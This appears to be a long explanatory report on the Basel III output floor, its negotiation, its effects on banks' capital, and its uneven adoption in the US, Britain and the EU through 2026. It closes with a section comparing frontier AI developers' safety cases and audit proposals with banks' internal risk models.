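The Committee gave its reasons in 2017. Studies had found that risk-weighted assets differed between banks in ways that the riskiness of their loans could not explain, and banks had an incentive to minimise risk weights when their models set the minimum capital. The Committee had also concluded that nobody could reliably model some assets, especially those that rarely default, although the industry had argued the opposite before Basel II began.

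The new rules removed some models entirely and took the loss given default (LGD) out of others:

| Type of asset or risk | Methods under Basel II | Methods after the 2017 reform |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in groups with revenues above €500 million | Standardised, foundation or advanced | Standardised or foundation |
| Banks and other financial institutions | Standardised, foundation or advanced | Standardised or foundation |
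| Other companies | Standardised, foundation or advanced | No change, but minimum values for inputs |
| Governments | Standardised, foundation or advanced | No change |
| Households, including mortgages | Standardised or advanced | No change, but minimum values for inputs |
| Shares the bank owns | Standardised or models | Standardised only |
| Operational risk | Four methods, one of them a model | One standardised method |

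For large companies, a bank still estimates the probability of default (PD), but the regulator now supplies the loss given default (LGD). On the earlier book of 100 million of company loans with a PD of 1%, a bank that estimated LGD at 30% needed 4.92 million of capital. With the regulator's figure, which the Committee lowered from 45% to 40% for ordinary unsecured company loans, it needs 6.56 million, a third more. The results of the Committee's loan test supported restricting LGD, but the banks in that test had disagreed most about governments. Forvis Mazars' *The Basel Committee finalises the Basel III agreements* notes that the Committee left the rules for governments unchanged.

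Where banks kept their models, the Committee set minimum values for PD, LGD and exposure at default (KPMG, 2017). It increased the minimum PD from 0.03% to 0.05%, which raises the lowest possible risk weight for a company loan with an LGD of 45% from 14.4% to 19.65%. The minimum LGD is 25% for an unsecured company loan and 5% for a mortgage. Basel II had set the mortgage minimum at 10% for its first three years.

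These minimum values rule out only the most extreme estimates. A bank that reports both minimums for its mortgages gets a risk weight of 0.7%, so at the 8% rate it needs about €55,000 of capital for every €100 million of loans. The minimums would also have made little difference in Germany. In the group of company loans where Behn and colleagues found the largest errors, the average reported PD was already above the new minimum.

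The Committee abolished the models for operational risk because fines for misconduct and failures of internal controls are hard to predict from a bank's past. The replacement multiplies a measure of the bank's income by a factor that depends on its losses over the previous ten years, though a country may fix that factor at one. Abolishing the models did not always tighten the requirements. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2025) found that 27 large banks using such models in 2023 needed about 50% more capital than under the simplest of the old formulas. Banks in the Americas had suffered heavy losses after the crisis, and their models still included those losses. Outside the Americas, most of the models gave lower capital requirements than the simple formulas, as one would expect if banks adopt models to save capital.

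The Committee dealt with trading desks separately and finished those rules in January 2019.

### The output floor

Since the input limits left so much room, the Committee also limited the result. The output floor compares a bank's total risk-weighted assets with what they would be if it used no models at all:

```
risk-weighted assets that count = the higher of
    (a) risk-weighted assets using the bank's approved models
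    (b) 72.5% × risk-weighted assets using only standardised approaches
```

Models can therefore lower a bank's risk-weighted assets by at most 27.5%. The old floor was based on Basel I, and countries applied it inconsistently, partly because many no longer used Basel I for anything else.

Here are two banks that would each have risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standardised approach:

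| € billion | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets, models | 50 | 80 |
| Floor (72.5% of 100) | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Risk-weighted assets that count | 72.5 | 80 |
| Capital at 8%, without the floor | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| Capital at 8%, with the floor | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Extra capital needed | 1.8 | 0 |

Bank A's requirement rises by 45%, and Bank B's doesn't change. If Bank A had €6.5 billion of capital, its capital ratio would drop from 13% to 9% without the bank losing any money.

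When the floor binds, it also removes a bank's gain from lowering its estimates further. Without the floor, Bank A would save €0.4 billion of capital by lowering its PDs and LGDs enough to cut its modelled risk-weighted assets from €50 billion to €45 billion. With the floor, it saves nothing. It could also correct an optimistic model without needing more capital, as long as the modelled figure didn't exceed €72.5 billion. This works even if the supervisor never catches or punishes the bank, which is a great advantage when defaults are too rare to reveal a bad estimate.

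Bank B, by contrast, can cut its modelled figure by 10%, from 80 to 72, and save €0.6 billion, almost as much as the €0.64 billion it would have saved without the floor. Further cuts save it nothing. Supervisors still depend on inspections and comparisons to find low estimates at banks above the floor. If Bank B's true risk matches the standardised figure of 100, its original figure of 80 already understates that risk by a fifth without triggering the floor.

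Banks must also publish their risk-weighted assets under the standardised approaches (Basel Committee, 2017). An investor can then see that Bank A's models halve its risk-weighted assets, and ask why. This comparison was nearly impossible when banks published only the modelled figure.

### How the Committee arrived at 72.5%

European banks opposed having a floor at all. In December 2016 their lobby group, the European Banking Federation, sent the Committee's chairman, Stefan Ingves, a letter titled *Finalisation of Basel III without output floors* (2016). The federation supported finishing the reform as long as it had "no significant impact on any jurisdiction", and it called the floor a major point of concern.

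European banks had more at stake than American banks. They tend to keep the mortgages they make, and much of their other lending goes to companies without a credit rating. American banks sell many of their mortgages to government-linked agencies, and American law already limited how far models could reduce a large bank's requirement. According to the Basel Committee's data for mid-2024, among large banks not yet using the final Basel III rules, risk-weighted assets were 32% of total assets in Europe and 52% in the Americas. Each side could cite such figures because, as the Committee notes, a low percentage can come from safe assets or from aggressive models.

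Deutsche Bundesbank's *Basel III reform* describes the level of the output floor as the last issue to be settled. According to press reports in 2017, the Americans wanted 75%, while France and Germany were unwilling to go above 70%. On 7 December 2017 the central bank governors and heads of supervision agreed on 72.5%, halfway between the two reported positions. Nobody had calculated this figure from evidence on how far models understate risk. The Dutch bank ING told its clients the next day that the package was somewhat milder for banks than people had initially feared.

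The Europeans also got time. The floor was to start at 50% in 2022 and reach 72.5% in 2027, and the Committee later moved every date back by a year because of the pandemic. Until the final year, a country may also limit the increase in a bank's risk-weighted assets to 25%. For Bank A, the schedule works out like this:

| Year | Floor | Risk-weighted assets that count (€ billion) | With the 25% limit (€ billion) |
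|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 2024 | 55% | 55 | 55 |
| 2025 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| 2026 | 65% | 65 | 62.5 |
| 2027 | 70% | 70 | 62.5 |
| 2028 | 72.5% | 72.5 | 72.5 |

In a country that uses the limit, nearly half of Bank A's increase comes in the last year. The bank therefore has a decade from the agreement to raise capital or change its business, and to lobby against the last step.

### How many banks the floor affects

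The Committee regularly estimates which requirement will be the tightest for each bank once the rules fully apply. In an early estimate, made when the phase-in was due to end in 2027, the output floor was the tightest requirement for 41% of European banks, 34% of banks in the rest of the world and only 6% of banks in the Americas (Risk.net, *Revised Basel output floor to bind 41% of European banks*). These regional differences explain most of the dispute over the floor's level.

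Later worldwide estimates were lower. Two other Risk.net headlines put the share of large banks that the floor would constrain at 29% (*Basel output floor to bind 29% of big banks*) and 25% (*Basel III output floor set to bind 25% of large banks*). Using end-2021 data, the Committee expected the floor to constrain 24% of banks by 2028, compared with 6% at the time (*Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*). By March 2025, the Committee had moved these shares from its printed reports to an online dashboard.

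The package's effect on capital requirements has become harder to judge. On end-2021 data, the full package would have raised the Tier 1 requirement of large European banks by 17.5%, almost half of it because of the output floor, according to *European banks set for 17.5% capital hike under Basel III*. The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026), which uses data from June 2025, puts the remaining increase for these banks at 1.0%. The requirement falls by 1.7% for large banks in the Americas and rises by 3.9% for those in the rest of the world. The average across all large banks is a 1.7% increase.

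The report measures only the change still to come, not the full effect of the reform. By June 2025, European Union banks were already reporting under most of the new rules, so the report leaves out any increase that had already happened. According to the Basel Committee, the output floor was in effect in around 80% of its member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025. For smaller banks in the 2026 report, the floor still adds 3.6% to the requirement, though a lower leverage requirement offsets most of this.

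Warnings that banks would run short of capital have proved too pessimistic. GlobalCapital's *EBA* article reports a European Banking Authority estimate that the rules could leave European banks up to €135 billion short. In the Committee's June 2025 data, the total shortfall across its worldwide sample was about €1 billion. Most of the forecasts assumed that banks would not react, but banks had years of notice, and large banks had by then increased their best-quality capital from €1.2 trillion in 2011 to €3.0 trillion.

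### Safe mortgages and unrated companies

The main objection to the output floor is that it treats safe loans as if they were riskier. Ehmann and Facino (2021), of the consultancy Copenhagen Economics, argue that the floor makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk. Mortgages are the usual example. The new standardised approach gives a 30% risk weight to a mortgage worth 60% to 80% of the home's value. If a bank's model gives 12% and the floor applies, each new mortgage of this kind counts at 72.5% of 30%, or 21.75%.

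For a mortgage of €300,000, the output floor raises the Tier 1 requirement from about €3,100 to €5,500. If capital costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than deposits, as in the earlier example, the difference is about €200 a year, or 0.07 percentage points on the interest rate. If the mortgages are as safe as the model implies, this is a real but small cost to borrowers. The floor wouldn't affect a bank that held only such mortgages, because the leverage ratio would already require €9,000 for each one.

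The floor also makes the capital for a loan depend on what else the bank owns, which the IRB formula was designed to avoid. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of these mortgages and €100 billion of company loans. Its model gives the company loans a risk weight of 85%, and the standardised approach gives them 100%. The bank's modelled risk-weighted assets are €97 billion and the floor is €94.25 billion, so the floor has no effect and the mortgages still count at 12%. If the bank slightly lowered its risk estimates for the company loans, it would reach the floor. Its managers might reasonably conclude that a mix of businesses is the best way to keep the benefit of their mortgage model.

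Companies without a credit rating have a stronger complaint. The standardised approach generally gives them a risk weight of 100%, compared with 50% for a company with a single-A rating. For a company with a PD of 0.1%, the bank's formula gives a risk weight of about 26%, but a bank at the floor has to apply 72.5%. On the same assumptions as for the mortgage, that adds about 0.3 percentage points to the company's interest rate. Many sound European firms have no rating because they borrow from banks and never issue bonds.

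The German records suggest that the bank's risk weight may be less accurate than the floor's. For the safest-looking quarter of loans, the reported PD of 0.06% gives a risk weight of about 19% for an unsecured loan, while the actual default rate of 0.53% gives about 64%. The floor's 72.5% is a little higher than that, but much closer to it than the model's 19%. The long-run figure is probably lower than 64%, because there was a recession in those years, but it would have to be below about 46% for the model to be closer than the floor.

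### Errors in the regulator's table

For a bank at the floor, the regulator's table determines the capital requirement, so mistakes in the table matter more. The bank can also profit from them. If its model gives one unrated company a risk weight of 40% and another 150%, a loan to either adds 72.5% of its value to the bank's risk-weighted assets, but the riskier company pays more interest. Basel I encouraged the same cherry-picking, though the bank now has a good model to help it choose. Colliard warns that floors can also make riskier banks report less honestly, but nobody has measured either effect.

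A regulator's error also affects many banks at once, as the 20% weight for top-rated mortgage bonds did before the crisis. If the weight for mortgages is now too low, every bank bound by the floor will have too little capital for them. Banks' own models tend to have similar errors because they rely on the same few decades of data, but each bank at least has its own borrowers' records and some reason to notice when those records get worse.

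The floor may also weaken checks on models. A correction of 12%, the average result of the ECB's review, would raise Bank A's modelled figure from 50 to 56 but leave its capital requirement at €5.8 billion. Bank A would have little reason to resist the inspectors, but also little reason to spend money on a better model, and the ECB would gain less from inspecting it.

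## Adoption and retreat in the United States, Britain and the European Union

Nine years after the December 2017 agreement, the European Union has partly phased in an output floor and may weaken it, Britain is about to introduce one, and American regulators plan not to adopt one.

### The American floor of 2010

The United States already had a stricter floor than Basel III's. The Collins Amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, forbids regulators to set lower capital requirements for large banks than for banks in general. Ordinary American banks use fixed risk weights, so a large bank can't use its own models to get below the requirement those weights produce.

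Regulators applied this by making the largest banks calculate their requirements twice, once with the standardised approach and once with their own models. The stricter result counts, as Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026) explains. In effect, the American floor is 100% of the standardised figure, compared with 72.5% in Basel III. Here are three banks that would each have risk-weighted assets of $100 billion under the standardised approach:

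| Risk-weighted assets that count ($ billion) | Models give 50 | Models give 80 | Models give 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel III with the full output floor | 72.5 | 80 | 110 |
| American rules today | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| American proposal of March 2026 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

(The last row ignores changes to the risk weights themselves.)

Under today's American rules, a loan model can raise a bank's capital requirement but never lower it below the standardised figure. If that figure is 100, a bank whose model already produces 100 or less gains nothing by understating risk further, while a bank whose model produces 110 can still save capital by bringing its figure down to 100. This limit probably explains why large American banks did little to defend their loan models when regulators proposed to abolish them.

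### The 2023 plan

The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency proposed their version of the 2017 package in July 2023. It would have removed the loan models and added a standardised charge for operational risk. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the work. The agencies estimated that the affected banks would have needed 16% more common equity, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

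Banks lobbied hard against the plan. According to Holland & Knight, critics objected mainly that it required more capital than the Basel Committee did. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, worried that it would count some risks twice. Every year the Federal Reserve estimates how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession, and it uses this stress test to set an extra buffer above the bank's minimum capital. The estimate already included trading losses and operational losses such as fines, and the plan would also raise the minimum charge for those risks.

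In a September 2024 speech, Barr described a softer version. EconoTimes puts the increase under that version at 9% for the most important banks. The agencies never formally proposed it, and in March 2026 they withdrew the 2023 plan and started again under Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman.

### What the March 2026 proposal does to models

The agencies issued three linked proposals, totalling more than 1,500 pages, on 19 March 2026 and took comments until 18 June (Mondaq's *Loosening The Reins* (2026)). The first covers the largest banks, generally those with at least $700 billion in assets, and lets smaller banks opt in. The second lowers the fixed risk weights for most other banks. The third reduces the surcharge on the banks whose failure would do the most damage.

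For loans, the largest banks would make a single standardised calculation, with more detailed risk weights than before. A mortgage's weight would depend on the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the weight of some consumer loans would depend on the borrower's payment history. A loan to an investment-grade company would get a weight of 65%.

American law bars regulators from relying on credit rating agencies to decide whether a company is investment grade, so the bank makes that assessment itself. Its judgement still affects its capital requirement, but much less than under the Basel formula. If the alternative is a risk weight of 100%, an investment-grade assessment cuts the capital required for a $100 million loan from $8 million to $5.2 million, and a more optimistic assessment cuts it no further. Under the formula, a low enough PD estimate could bring the weight below 20%.

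Operational risk models would go too. The replacement is a charge based on a bank's income and expenses, which ignores its past losses.

Banks could still use models for their trading desks, with their supervisor's approval. The proposal broadly follows the Basel Committee's 2019 trading rules, which replace value-at-risk with the average size of extreme losses, but omits the output floor. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, objects that the standardised result would even cap the trading requirement. Arnal and Lannoo (2026), in *Do Not Blame Basel*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, write more cautiously that the cap could apply in some cases, with the supervisor's approval.

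A cap of this kind lowers required capital even if the bank builds its model honestly and the model is right on average. Suppose a trading business has risk-weighted assets of $10 billion every year under the standardised approach, but $8 billion one year and $12 billion the next under the bank's model. Under Basel III, a bank well above its floor would count $8 billion and then $12 billion, an average of $10 billion. With the cap, it would count $8 billion and then $10 billion, an average of $9 billion, because the model's figure applies only when it is lower.

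Keeping models for trading and dropping them for loans is reasonable, because supervisors can check trading models much faster. But Sizova found that American banks under-reported their trading risk more after 2013 than before. Checking these models also requires supervisors, and Barr says the Federal Reserve has cut its supervisory staff by over 30%.

### Where the reduction in capital comes from

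The headline estimate is that the largest banks would need 4.8% less common equity. Hardly any of this comes from the decisions about models. The breakdown below uses figures from Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) and Getlen (2026), in *The Newly Proposed Rules on Banks’ Capital Requirements*:

| Change | Common equity requirement of the largest banks |
|---|---|
| New rules for loans, trading and operational risk | +1.4% |
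| Lower surcharge | −3.8% |
| Both together | −2.4% |
| With the changes to the stress test as well | −4.8% |

On the same basis as the last row, the requirement falls by 5.2% for other large banks and by 7.8% for banks with less than $100 billion in assets, which don't take the stress test. At Barr's request, staff also added up all the changes across the banking system, including a looser leverage ratio that regulators had already made final. Together, the changes reduce Tier 1 capital by $117 billion, or a little under 6%.

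These figures compare the plan with today's American rules, which require more capital in total. The staff told the Board that the plan would still require more capital overall than Basel III, but they gave no figure. Barr counts over 20 material departures from Basel III that reduce required capital. Both claims can be true, because barring American banks from using their own loan models could raise required capital by more than those departures lower it. The plan is stricter than Basel III on loan models but looser on trading models.

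Most of the dispute about safety is over the surcharge. It depends partly on a bank's short-term borrowing from professional investors, the kind of funding that Northern Rock and Bear Stearns could not renew. When the Federal Reserve designed the surcharge, it expected this component to make up about 20% of a bank's score, but the share turned out to be about 30%. The proposal would bring it back to 20%. Barr instead concludes from the higher share that the problem was bigger than the Board had thought.

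The staff replied that such borrowing has stayed at around 20% of these banks' total assets. Measured against risk-weighted assets, as Barr does, it rose from about 30% to 40% between 2016 and 2024. The staff attribute part of that rise to banks buying more low-risk assets since the pandemic. This is a fair criticism of Barr's measure, but it doesn't show that 20% of total assets is safe.

### Bowman's case and Barr's dissent

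The Federal Reserve Board voted 6–1 to publish each proposal, with Barr dissenting. The FDIC's three-member board was unanimous (ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026)).

Bowman's main argument is that the post-crisis rules demand too much capital for low-risk lending, which pushes mortgages and business loans towards lenders that aren't banks. Getlen reports that these lenders now make roughly half of new construction loans in the United States. This is evidence that banks have lost business, but it doesn't show that capital rules were the cause, and construction loans aren't the low-risk lending Bowman's argument is about.

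Bowman also argued that regulators should ask whether a departure from Basel III matches capital to risk, not whether it complies with the agreement. She pointed out that the most significant departure, dropping the loan models, leaves American banks with higher capital charges than their foreign competitors. But American banks have benefited little from those models since the Collins Amendment, so abolishing them adds little burden.

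Barr supported adopting Basel III and backed several parts of the package, but he called the overall reduction "unnecessary and unwise". He wanted the largest banks to keep doing two calculations, because each method can catch risks the other misses. He added that doing both also ensures compliance with the Collins Amendment. If the new method gave a large bank a lower requirement than the approach for ordinary banks, the rule might conflict with the amendment.

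Barr and the staff disagreed about capital for trading partly because they counted different things. Changes to market risk capital alone, including the effect of the stress test, would cut the largest banks' requirements by about 6%. The staff's broader count, which also includes derivatives and operational risk from trading, shows a moderate increase.

The staff conceded that lower requirements could make bank failures and crises more likely, but judged the increase immaterial. They said capital requirements would remain at least as strict as before the pandemic. Another governor, Lisa Cook, voted to publish the proposals but reserved judgement on whether they made the rules more accurate, since more detailed risk weights aren't necessarily better.

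### Waiting for the final American rule

The Federal Reserve finished one part of the programme on 30 September 2026, when it adopted the changes to the stress test, again by 6–1. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed will now ask for comments on its models and scenarios every year and average the test results over two years. The stress test matters more once the second capital calculation is gone, because it relies on the regulator's models rather than the banks'. Annual comments may expose errors in those models, but they also give banks a regular chance to argue for lower projected losses.

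On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the Board to approve the capital rules by the end of the month (Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*). News reports up to 4 December showed no vote. The final text could still differ from the March proposal, but according to Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, bankers and lawyers no longer expect large changes.

Banks and regulators still disagree about credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as the unused part of a credit card limit. Banks currently need no capital for these. The proposal would count 10% of the unused amount as an exposure, so an unused $8,000 would add $800. Banks say they might then offer less credit. Regulators answer that a bank might not cancel its customers' credit in a crisis. The conduits of 2007 are evidence for the regulators' view, because banks had needed little or no capital for their promises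 to those companies until they had to keep them.

### Britain's timetable

British regulators published their final rules in January 2026. The rules take effect on 1 January 2027, two years later than originally planned. Banks may use their existing trading models until 1 January 2028, which gives Britain time to see the American rules and perhaps match them. A regulator describes this timetable in Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2026), a summary of a seminar for regulators and banks.

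Britain has kept 2030 as the date for the full output floor, so the delay removes the early steps of the phase-in, and the floor should start at about 60% in 2027. Banks get two more years without a floor but less time to adjust once it starts. British regulators also have a legal duty to consider competitiveness, though this duty ranks below financial stability.

### The European Union's timetable and its exceptions

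The European Union began applying most of the final Basel III rules in January 2025. Its output floor started at 50%, stands at 55% in 2026 and rises to 72.5% in 2030, two years after the date the Basel Committee set. The rules apply to all banks, while the American plan covers only the largest.

The EU also applies the floor to individual subsidiaries as well as to whole groups, although a country may exempt subsidiaries whose parent is in the same country. The bank in the last section with €100 billion of mortgages and €100 billion of company loans avoided the floor because of its mix of business. But if it moved the mortgages into a subsidiary in another EU country, the subsidiary would have to count them at €21.75 billion under the full floor instead of the €12 billion the bank's model gave.

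Temporary exceptions weaken the floor for the loans that European banks complained about most. Until the end of 2032, a bank may use a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% for a company without a credit rating if the bank's own PD estimate is no higher than 0.5%. Countries may also allow lower weights for some mortgages. Arnal and Lannoo note that the law allows an extension of up to four years, to the end of 2036.

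The exception for companies relies on banks' own estimates of the probability of default (PD), which the floor was meant to guard against. In the German records, the safest-looking quarter of company loans had PDs far below the 0.5% limit, but their actual defaults implied a risk weight of about 64%. With the exception, the full floor sets a minimum risk weight of only 72.5% of 65%, or about 47%.

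The EU has also postponed the new trading rules twice, most recently to January 2027. In April 2026 the European Commission drafted further temporary measures to soften the rules' effect on capital once they start.

### The 2026 argument over the European floor

In 2026 the European Commission asked banks and others how EU rules affected the competitiveness of European banks. Its questions included whether the 72.5% floor was right and whether the temporary exceptions should become permanent.

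The European Banking Federation, which had opposed any floor in 2016, now asked for longer exceptions, a floor applied only at group level and a more risk-sensitive calibration. Cutting the 72.5% figure itself was a lower priority. That ordering makes sense for its members, because a permanent exception would lower the floor from 72.5% to 47% of the loans' value for a bank that lends mainly to unrated companies with low PDs. Cutting the headline figure to 65% without an exception would lower it only to 65%. Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, likewise finds that making the temporary relief permanent would give the biggest cut by 2033.

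The banks claim more broadly that high requirements restrict lending and leave them at a disadvantage. An industry speaker at the Eurofi seminar said that common equity ratios averaged about 16% at EU banks and 13% at American ones. The speaker also said that supervisors' extra demands had absorbed €100 billion of capital at the 15 largest EU banks since 2021, and so restricted up to €1.5 trillion of financing.

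The ratios are misleading because risk-weighted assets make up a much smaller share of total assets in Europe. The share was 32% in Europe and 52% in the Americas in the Basel Committee's mid-2024 data. At those shares, a European bank with a 16% ratio has about €5.10 of common equity for every €100 of total assets, and an American bank with a 13% ratio has about $6.80 for every $100. These amounts are rough because accounting rules differ and European banks keep more safe mortgages. The €1.5 trillion figure is based on banks using all of the released capital to support new loans worth 15 times as much, and paying none of it to shareholders.

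The ECB's supervisors support the floor and have warned governments not to cut capital requirements for the sake of competitiveness. An ECB analysis estimated that the largest EU banks would face stricter requirements under the current American rules than under the EU's own, while medium-sized banks would face somewhat looser ones. Arnal and Lannoo advise treating this estimate with caution because the ECB published few details of its method. The American proposal would narrow the gap.

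Arnal and Lannoo make the fullest case against weakening the floor. Their strongest argument is that the American plan is no precedent, because it abolishes the loan models that Europe's floor is meant to limit. If the EU copied the American treatment of loans, a bank whose models cut its risk-weighted assets from 100 to 50 would have to count 100 instead of 72.5, unless the EU also lowered its fixed weights.

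They also argue that reopening the rules to simplify them would add costs, because banks have already paid for new systems, and would leave the EU without the standing to demand full implementation elsewhere. Where they see a real international distortion, as in trading, they prefer narrow and temporary relief. They warn that a series of exceptions, each defensible on its own, could gradually weaken the floor.

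They are less convincing when they say there is no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending in the euro area. The German banks with loan models increased their lending faster than the others, so lower requirements may well lead to more loans. But many of the extra loans went to companies whose risk the banks had understated, so the increase in lending doesn't show whether lowering the requirements was worthwhile.

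On 17 July 2026 the Commission promised "clear proposals" on the floor and on the exceptions for unrated companies and mortgages, with legislation due in the first quarter of 2027 (Mondaq (2026)). In an interview for The Business Times' *Europe seeking ‘balance’ in review of capital rule ditched by US*, the EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, played down the idea of abolishing the floor and hinted at more temporary changes. Like the banks, she argued that the floor is particularly hard on Europe's many unrated companies. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would still have to agree to any change.

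### How delays spread

Officials in each jurisdiction now point to the others. Britain postponed its trading-model rules to align them with the American ones. The Commission cited delays and departures elsewhere as one reason for its concern about EU banks. Asked whether weakening the floor would damage Europe's standing, Albuquerque replied that others weren't faithfully implementing Basel either. An American official told the Board in March that other jurisdictions were still completing their rules and that the United States should find out what adjustments they were making.

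Barr had warned at the same meeting that rejecting the output floor would encourage others to follow in a "race to the bottom". The Commission's promise came four months later. The timing fits his warning but doesn't prove him right, because European banks had fought the floor for a decade and the EU had written its exceptions into law before the American proposal appeared. A regulator at the Eurofi seminar blamed lobbying by large international banks for many of the differences. A bank that operates in several countries can tell each government that the others have looser rules, and this is hard to refute because comparing the rules is complicated.

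Delay alone saves banks money. The EU's phase-in is later than the Basel timetable, so the European bank whose models halve its standardised risk-weighted assets of €100 billion needs less capital in every year from 2024 to 2029. If it holds the 8% minimum and capital costs 8 percentage points a year more than deposits, it saves about €290 million over those six years.

The table counts the years from the agreement of December 2017 to the full floor:

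| Jurisdiction | Main rules start | Full output floor | Years from agreement | New trading rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee's timetable | January 2023 | January 2028 | 10 | January 2023 |
| European Union | January 2025 | January 2030 | 12 | January 2027 |
| European Union, exceptions included | January 2025 | End of 2032, or 2036 if extended | 15 or 19 | January 2027 |
| Britain | January 2027 | January 2030 | 12 | January 2027; models January 2028 |
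| United States | Final vote expected December 2026 | None planned | Not applicable | Part of the same vote |

Basel I took four and a half years to reach full force. Basel III has taken longer, partly because of harder rules and a pandemic, but some of the delay was avoidable. An industry representative at the Eurofi seminar said that Japan's large banks had been applying Basel III since March 2024 and had kept stable capital ratios.

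## AI developers' safety cases compared with banks' models

Safety cases, like regulators' use of banks' loan models, arose from dissatisfaction with crude rules. Companies in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries used to show that a design was safe by following detailed rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did little to make companies think through what could go wrong. Companies then began to argue for the safety of their own designs, and regulators or other reviewers judged the arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explores using this approach for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose ones.

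### What a safety case contains

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The table summarises their sketch of a case for a widely available AI assistant. They offer it as an illustration and don't claim such a case would be good enough.

| Part | What the developer sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system, its users and the conditions under which the argument holds | Anyone with a free account can use the assistant, and automatic monitoring flags misuse. The case expires once the system has improved by more than a set margin |
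| Objective | What "safe enough" means | A chance of less than 1 in 10 million a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more |
| Argument | Why the system meets the objective | The system isn't capable enough to cause such an event, even if it attempts to |
| Evidence | Support for each step of the argument | Capability tests, experts' advice on which abilities matter, a report by outside testers and a forecast of later improvements |

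The developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release the system. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines the case, and the board or a regulator then decides. The burden of proof is on the developer, because reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Basel II also put the burden of proof on the bank.

Many developers already publish safety frameworks, company-wide policies that list dangerous abilities and set out precautions for systems that acquire them. A safety case covers a single system and must explain why following the framework makes that system safe enough. For example, if the framework allowed the release of any system scoring below 50% on a test of biological knowledge, the safety case would have to justify that limit.

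The argument in the table holds only while systems lack dangerous abilities. For a more capable system, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards are effective or that the system won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably. They also report little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners there consider them effective.

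### The rules in late 2026

Developers and governments have adopted parts of this idea. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, replacing earlier commitments to pause or halt with Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta 2026). In September OpenAI issued a statement on safety cases before frontier training runs. A developer that made its case before training, rather than at release, would have to rely on forecasts and on tests of earlier systems, because the new system wouldn't exist yet.

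The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models for a Model Report when they put a model on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the model safe enough, and the developer largely decides which later changes are big enough to require revisiting that justification. For systems that a company uses only internally, the main document is the company's general safety framework.

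American states are concentrating on outside checks. An Illinois law provides for audits from 2028. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme under which it may approve up to five private organisations to certify AI companies, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports. In Congress, a bill introduced in July 2026 would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors, who would report to federal overseers. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants safety cases to be a core part of any federal system of pre-release checks.

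### Who compares AI with banking

Mehta makes the most direct published comparison with banks' internal models. He notes that banks choose favourable assumptions in their models to lower their risk-weighted assets, and he expects AI developers to do the same with any measure of risk that regulators adopt. He proposes a counterpart to the output floor in response. His main concern, however, is risk that builds up at several companies at once. For example, a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its competitors' systems before any of them can respond. He therefore adapts six parts of Basel III, including the surcharge on the most important banks and the plans that banks must write for their own closure.

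Mehta also says where the analogy fails. A developer has no balance sheet of dangerous abilities for an auditor to check, and no market constantly reprices the risk the developer creates. AI systems change within weeks or months, whereas credit cycles last years. Central banks can lend to the financial system in a crisis, but nobody could do anything similar once a dangerous AI system had spread.

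*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023), an earlier paper on AI within finance, notes that before 2008 the capital that failing institutions reported gave no sign of trouble, and that authorities have since moved away from internal models towards simple buffers. It advises authorities to watch for financial firms using AI to optimise against regulators' models.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes a more favourable view of finance. It surveys five industries and finds that finance relies mainly on estimated probabilities, with regulators' stress tests as a backstop. It suggests that AI developers could estimate the harm their systems might cause, independent experts could audit the estimates, and regulators could compare the results with limits set in advance. This is close to Basel II without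 the formula. The paper's account of finance doesn't cover the evidence that banks understated their risks.

Other proposals draw on different parts of finance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, start from the audit of company accounts and argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which proposes licensed private regulators, cites the credit rating agencies as a warning, since they gave top ratings to mortgage bonds that soon became junk. AI Frontiers warns of a similar danger if developers choose and pay the firms that certify them. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. Lawfare's *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* recommends an industry body under government supervision,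 like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. The newsletter Open Banker points to the internal controls that banks already apply to their quantitative models, including those that use AI.

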